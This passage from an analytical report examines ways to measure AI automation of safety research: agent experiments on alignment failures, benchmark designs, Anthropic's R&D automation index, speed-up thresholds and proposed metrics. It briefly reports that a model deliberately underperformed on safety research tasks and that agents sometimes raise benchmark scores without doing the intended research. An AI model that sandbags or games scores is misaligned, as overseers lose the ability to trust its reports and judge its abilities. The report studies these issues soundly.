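where 1 is a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the team combined the results by multiplying them and taking the corresponding root, which gives the geometric mean. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 63. A method that made no progress on one of them would score 0, so agents couldn't succeed by neglecting a difficult benchmark.

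These percentages are not comparable with PGR, because closing the whole gap here requires a perfect score, while a PGR of 1 requires only matching a student trained on correct labels.

The original August document from Anthropic gives the best result for each failure:

| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% |
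| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

Ranking the failures by the number of mini-papers the agents wrote, one for each method, would put sycophancy first and reward hacking last, but ranking them by results puts reward hacking above sycophancy. The failures differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't prove that more attempts lead to less progress, but it does show that the number of attempts can be a poor measure of what they achieved.

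The percentages come from benchmarks on which the agents were trying to improve scores, so the team ran three further tests. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The last test used Petri, an automated tool that looks for bad behaviour in simulated conversations with a model. The agents' methods improved the results for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is the best of these tests because nobody had used it to choose the methods.

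People contributed to this success by choosing the benchmarks. When agents optimised for only one benchmark for a failure, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven failures. The team implemented each idea and trained a model with it three times.

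The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and took an average of 6.4 hours. If that is elapsed time with five agents running, the model fees came to about $128, at $4 an hour per agent. One human idea could cost up to $1,200 at $150 an hour. Neither figure includes training compute.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, for two reasons. The people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing the results, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. If 150 methods were equally good and random error gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring method would appear about 8 points better than it was.

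The human baseline was also weak for three of the seven failures, where no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to outscore the best human idea.

The most striking comparison in Anthropic's summary is on deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. The first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages the ideas of all six researchers who worked on deception. The summary also reports that the agents' best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human idea. This implies that the best human idea closed between about 62 and 71 per cent of the gap, depending on which run the comparison refers to and whether it means 20 per cent or 20 percentage points. The agents were still ahead of the best human idea, but by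 much less than the averages suggest.

Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. A later experiment could test whether agents are better researchers than people by giving both groups the same computing budget and feedback, then comparing their best methods on a new benchmark.

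In August the team published the study on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The main results did not change in the arXiv version, but the team removed "Reliably" from the title and specified "Well-characterized" failures. In the abstract, they changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving general capability" and the human researchers' "methods" to "one-shot methods". They also dropped a claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, and referred instead to evaluations specified in advance. The new wording is more accurate, since people still use judgement when they choose the benchmarks.

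In a smaller trial, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 optimised its data against the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, the audit covered only ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training. The result is promising evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's normal training.

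### Who chooses the problem?

In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues place the weak-to-strong experiment at an early stage of automation. At a later stage, they expect agents to invent new lines of research and measures for them, as people did with weak-to-strong training and PGR.

*Aligning Autoresearch*, published on 30 October 2026 by researchers from Meta and three American universities, tested a step in that direction. The team asked an agent using Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents, and to revise each one over ten rounds. A harder benchmark gives lower scores, provided that its tasks are valid and possible to solve. To test whether the difficulty was specific to the models involved in building a benchmark, the team also gave the finished versions to Claude Opus 5:

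| Benchmark | Human direction at the start | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether authors have answered a reviewer's criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Judging whether authors have answered a reviewer's criticism | Detailed instructions and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
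| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | Detailed instructions and selected sources | 84.4 |

Without human help, the agent produced a benchmark that could barely distinguish strong models. A one-sentence goal helped somewhat, and detailed direction helped more. People could also get a project improving again after it had stalled. On a third benchmark, about finding hard-to-notice bugs that spoil a training run, the team made two copies of the project after five rounds. In one copy, a person gave three instructions on how to make the tasks realistic, and Muse Spark's score on the benchmark fell to 64.2. In the copy without those instructions, its score fell only to 88.1.

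The agent received detailed instructions and selected sources together, so the study can't separate the value of one from that of the other. It includes only one run without human direction, and each benchmark had just ten tasks. Muse Spark itself judged whether the tasks were valid, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The team expects the results to change as models improve, and proposes repeating the test to track this.

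### A benchmark from outside the companies

Outsiders can build tests of this kind too. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026), a project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested ten agents on an interpretability task. A sparse autoencoder had already split a model's internal activity into 131,072 features. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, an agent had to find the feature that matched best by writing sample texts and seeing which features responded.

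The benchmark compares the feature the agent chose with one that experts had selected. A three-part score measures how prominently a feature responds to the concept, whether it ignores similar but unrelated texts, and whether amplifying the feature, which researchers call steering, makes the model produce the concept.

| Measure | Expert's feature | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
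| Selectivity | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The best agents were almost as good as experts at recognising a concept's feature, but only a little more than half as good at finding a feature that changed the model's behaviour. A forecaster who saw only the selectivity score, which measures the first skill, would think that agents had nearly caught up with experts. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

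Agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of AI capability. By Ren and colleagues' test of separability, a benchmark like this adds little information beyond a capability score. That matters less here than for a benchmark of a model's safety, because better general reasoning should make an agent a better researcher. But a rising score could reflect general progress in AI rather than any special effort to automate safety research.

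In the forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for a much larger benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. No such benchmark exists yet, though several cover particular tasks. A public ranking could show researchers which work to delegate to which model, and give companies a reason to compete on safety research. It might also reveal sandbagging. The post cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. If so, a low score would not prove that a model lacked the ability.

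### Benchmark results as an indicator

For a forecaster, these experiments have two advantages over a count of papers. They measure the agents' results against a baseline, so a reader can see how much the agents improved on existing methods. The experimenters also set up the agents and record what they do, so a forecaster doesn't have to work out whether an AI did the research or rely on a conference's disclosure rules.

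Other people can also repeat the measurements. All three teams whose agents worked on alignment or interpretability problems released their code, and *Aligning Autoresearch* reused the weak-to-strong problem as one of 13 tasks in a separate test. Repeating the original weak-to-strong experiment at the same scale would cost about $18,000, a sixth of the $108,000 estimated earlier for having experts grade sixty papers.

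Repeating the experiment every year would require some changes. A PGR of 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement, so an observer could instead record how many hours or dollars a new agent needs to reach 0.9. The observer would also need new datasets, since the successful methods are now public and newer models may have learned them during training. Agents sometimes try to raise a benchmark score without doing the intended research, so people would still have to check how each agent got its score.

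The larger weakness of these measures is that they cover only research that someone can score, which leaves out conceptual work for which nobody has a reliable test. According to frmsaul, even some practical questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because it was unusually well suited to automation. That was sensible for a first experiment, but it means the result is not representative of alignment research as a whole.

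Companies also choose which experiments to run and publish. If a company tested its agents on twenty problems and reported only the two on which they did best, outsiders would overestimate the agents' ability. An outside group could fix a list of problems in advance and run every new public model on all of them, but this would still miss any stronger models that companies had not released.

The two kinds of indicator can differ greatly even for the same research:

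| Study | What the agents did | Human authors named | AI systems named as authors | Papers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 800 hours of research | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | More than 1,600 methods tried | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| *Aligning Autoresearch* | Benchmarks revised over ten rounds | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Tan and colleagues | 600 searches for features | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each study adds one paper to a plain count of research, however many agents took part, and nothing to a byline count. None would qualify as AI-authored at the main threshold, because people chose the research questions and designed the experiments. Wen and colleagues published their study as a blog post, so a count limited to peer-reviewed papers would leave it out. If Chen and colleagues had let the agents write a separate paper on the best method for each failure, the same experiments could have produced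 ten AI-authored papers.

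## Measuring AI's share of research work

The experiments with automated alignment researchers tested agents on problems that people had chosen, so they can't show how much of a company's everyday research agents now do. Observers need data on the research process to measure that, such as who did each task, how long it took and how much computing power it used. These data cover work that never becomes a paper, but companies usually report data on safety research together with data on the much larger effort to make AI more capable.

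### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
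- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without any human involvement.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

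Anthropic's own model graded the work, and small grading errors could change the result substantially because at least 64 per cent of the work was rated AL3, just below AL4, the "leads" level. If the model wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share of AI-led work would be about 19 per cent instead of 26. People could check the ratings by grading a random sample themselves.

The result also depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose Claude leads 98 of the 378 finest-grained categories, or 26 per cent, and the work in each of these would take a person two hours, compared with ten hours for each of the others. Claude would then lead only 6.5 per cent of the work measured in human hours (196 ÷ 2,996).

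The index combines safety and capability research in one figure. If a tenth of the work were safety research, the index would be 26 per cent whether Claude led none of the safety research and 29 per cent of the rest, or all of the safety research and 18 per cent of the rest.

### From share of work to speed

A company can hand much of its work to AI without making faster progress, so Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for speed. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI doing AI research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

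Anthropic's position on this threshold changed within three months. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's August risk report said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites later estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The estimated speed-up was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

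METR then published its outside assessment on 5 November. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gave a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

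Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the same on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In a system card from 9 November, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

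The evidence that AI alone doubled the pace is weaker than the headline figure suggests. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and other factors supplied the rest. More importantly for this indicator, all these figures measure progress in capabilities, and Anthropic has no equivalent threshold for the speed of safety research.

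### OpenAI's research intern

In early September, OpenAI also reported on its automation of research in a post called *Research acceleration*, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

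Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This rate excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60 per cent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 per cent without help. An intervention rate would be useful for tracking safety research if OpenAI reported it separately for safety tasks and included failures.

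According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has since published how its models' perplexity after pretraining has improved over time, and proposed this as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure suggests better models. It doesn't show how much of the research AI did, or whether safety research kept up.

### Time horizons and productivity trials

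METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

A time horizon for safety research would need its own tasks, such as finding a hidden goal in a model, reliable scoring, and measurements of how long skilled people take to do the tasks. Those measurements are expensive to collect. If two people each completed 50 tasks that took 40 hours apiece, the 4,000 hours would cost $600,000 at $150 an hour.

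Productivity trials compare how people perform with and without AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes one trial which found that AI tools from early 2025 could slow down experienced software developers. The tools have improved greatly since then, but trials are still useful because people's estimates of their own productivity can be very wrong.

Anthropic's staff illustrate the difficulty. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why:

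overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If s is 12 and p is 52 per cent, the work as a whole gets only 1.9 times faster. The staff could therefore be right about their own tasks even though the company's progress has only about doubled.

A trial with safety researchers would also need blind grading of the results, because a researcher who audits a model in half the time but misses its hidden goal has not become more productive.

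### CSET's indicators

*When AI Builds AI* came out of a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters, policy experts and AI company staff. It recommends three kinds of indicator.

The first is broad ability, such as completing long tasks, handling "messy" tasks with unclear goals, and learning new skills during a task. The second is benchmarks for AI research. Toner and colleagues arrange this research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, then coming up with ideas, then strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two steps.

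The third kind is evidence from inside companies, including spending, hiring, the size of the tasks that staff delegate, and how long companies use new models internally before releasing them. One suggestion is to track the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. This is close to counting AI-authored papers but would also include unpublished work.

Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as work that improves capabilities. A company could therefore report every indicator they list without revealing anything about safety research. Most of the indicators would work for safety research if companies collected them separately for their safety teams.

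New data may not settle the dispute between people who expect rapid automation and those who expect a plateau, because both sides can explain away unwelcome evidence. For example, models once struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those who expect a plateau could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expect rapid automation could see it as a software problem that would soon disappear. If AI automates more tasks, those who expect a plateau can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

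*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A sceptic could point to the lower figures, or to METR's warning that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Someone who expects rapid progress could reply that automating more research tasks will speed up progress further.

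People could dispute data on safety research in the same way. If agents led 80 per cent of safety tasks, one person might conclude that automation was nearly complete, and another that the remaining 20 per cent was the conceptual work that matters most. Recording results for each step of the ladder would at least show which kind of work remained.

### Why the safety-to-capability ratio matters

A rise in automation could be good or bad for safety, depending on which research speeds up more. The relevant quantity is

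safety-to-capability ratio = speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of capability research

One attempt to forecast which areas of AI research will be the first to speed up tenfold suggests that this ratio may fall below 1. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, combining the forecaster's judgement with ratings from three chatbots. A higher score means automation should speed up an area more easily. Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

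After weighting, feedback quality contributes most to capability research's lead, with an average score of 7.5 against 3.4 for safety research. Researchers can quickly see whether a new method makes training cheaper, but they often can't tell whether an alignment theory is right. Safety research scores better on its need for computing power (8.1 against 4.5), since extra AI labour helps less when researchers are waiting for chips. The forecaster gave these two factors equal weight. The weight on computing power would have to be about 2.2 times as large for the two fields' overall averages to be equal, so although the forecast is rough, a small change to this weight wouldn't change its conclusion.

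The order in which capability and safety research speed up could matter a great deal. Suppose capability research speeds up tenfold at the start of 2030 and safety research only at the start of 2032. In those two years, capability research would make as much progress as it would have made in 20 years at the old pace, while safety research would make only two years' worth. An index that combined them could still rise throughout, and a reader might take that as good news for automated safety research.

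Chan and colleagues noted that little data exists on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. Comparing AI's share of the work in each field is a useful first step, and two of Anthropic's published figures allow a rough comparison. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for all AI R&D and about 12 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven R&D.

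If AI-driven work uses a share d of all R&D computing power, its share in each field is

safety: 0.12d / 0.06 = 2d

other research: 0.88d / 0.94 = 0.94d

By this measure, safety research was about twice as AI-driven as the rest, whatever the value of d. This is encouraging, and somewhat surprising given the forecast. But the measurement covers a single week, and a large share of AI-driven computing doesn't prove that safety research sped up. Raj also reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

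The comparison depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. In November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, but it exempted safety, security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. The exemption gives staff a reason to describe borderline projects as safety research, which would also inflate safety's share of the work. Outside evaluators could test for this by classifying a random sample of projects without seeing the company's labels.

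### Measures for safety research

Companies could calculate the following measures for their safety teams and report the same figures for capability research:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety automation index | Share of safety tasks that AI leads, weighted by the time a person would need | The company, in its work records |
| Agents' share of safety hours | Agents' active hours ÷ (agents' active hours + safety staff's hours) | The company, in agent logs and staff records |
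| Agents' share of safety computing | Computing power for AI-driven safety work ÷ computing power for all safety work | The company, in its computing records |
| Intervention rate | Share of all safety tasks where agents failed or needed human help | The company, in agent logs |
| AI-found methods in released models | Share of a model's new safety methods that an agent first proposed | The company, in training records; some details may appear in system cards |

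Working hours are the easiest of these measures to misread. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026 the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Agents would therefore account for 86 per cent of the combined hours (6 ÷ 7), although Claude led only 26 per cent of R&D tasks that month.

iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out that agents' hours measure computing and tool use, not useful work. Agents also spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people, so counting whole sessions would make their hours look five times as long as counting active time.

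The share of safety methods that agents found is the best of the five measures. If a released model uses 12 new safety methods and agents proposed three of them, the share is 25 per cent. A company has to trust a method before using it in a product, so this measure reflects useful results more than activity. It would have excluded the agents' weak-to-strong method, which gave no clear improvement in Anthropic's production training. A company could still inflate the figure by splitting one method into several, so evaluators should decide what counts as a separate method.

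AI-driven safety computing would be the quickest measure to report, because Anthropic has already published the two figures in the calculation above and would only need to add d. If d were 30 per cent, agents would account for about 60 per cent of safety computing.

Outsiders can't verify any of this without access. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to its employees', and these evaluators could audit the figures. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with selected parties such as governments or auditors. Toner and colleagues also see a role for public reporting, but warn that strict legal requirements could lead companies to share less information informally. Given how much Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, companies and evaluators should agree before the work begins on which totals to publish.

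### The indicators compared

The table below compares these measures with paper counts and agent experiments. The delays and the ease of gaming are rough judgements.

| Indicator | What it measures | Does it separate safety research? | Who can check it? | Delay | How easy is it to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byline count | Papers that name an AI author, which depends on venue rules | Yes, after sorting papers by subject | Anyone | Months | Easy where venues allow AI authors |
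| Count based on detector scores | Papers with AI-written text | Yes, after sorting papers by subject | Anyone with the detector | Months | Easy, by rewriting the text |
| Surveyed count of accepted papers | Papers for which AI did most of the work | Yes | A panel with access to authors' records | About a year | Moderate, because authors may misreport |
| Quality-weighted share of papers | AI's share of good published research | Yes | A paid panel | One to two years | Hard |
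| Agent experiments | Results on a chosen safety problem | Yes | Anyone who can rerun the code | Months | Moderate, because companies choose what to publish |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of R&D tasks that AI leads | No | Anthropic and evaluators with access | Weeks | Moderate, because Anthropic chooses the categories and the rater |
| OpenAI's intervention rate | How often successful tasks needed human help | No | OpenAI | Weeks | Moderate, by choosing easier tasks |
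| Speed-up of capability progress | Change in the growth of benchmark scores | No, it covers only capabilities | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | Weeks | Moderate, by training for the benchmarks |
| Time horizon | Length of task that AI can complete | Only with a set of safety tasks | METR and others with the tasks | Weeks | Moderate, by training on similar tasks |
| Productivity trial | Effect of AI on people's speed and results | Yes, if participants do safety research | The researchers who run it | Months | Hard with random assignment and blind grading |
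| Researchers' impressions | What staff think AI contributes | Yes, if interviewers ask about it separately | Interviewers with access to staff | Days | Easy |
| Agents' share of safety hours or computing | Resources that agents use | Yes | The company and evaluators with access | Weeks | Easy, by running more agents or relabelling work |
| AI-found safety methods in released models | Agents' results that a company trusts enough to use | Yes | The company and evaluators with access | Months | Hard if evaluators decide what counts as a method |
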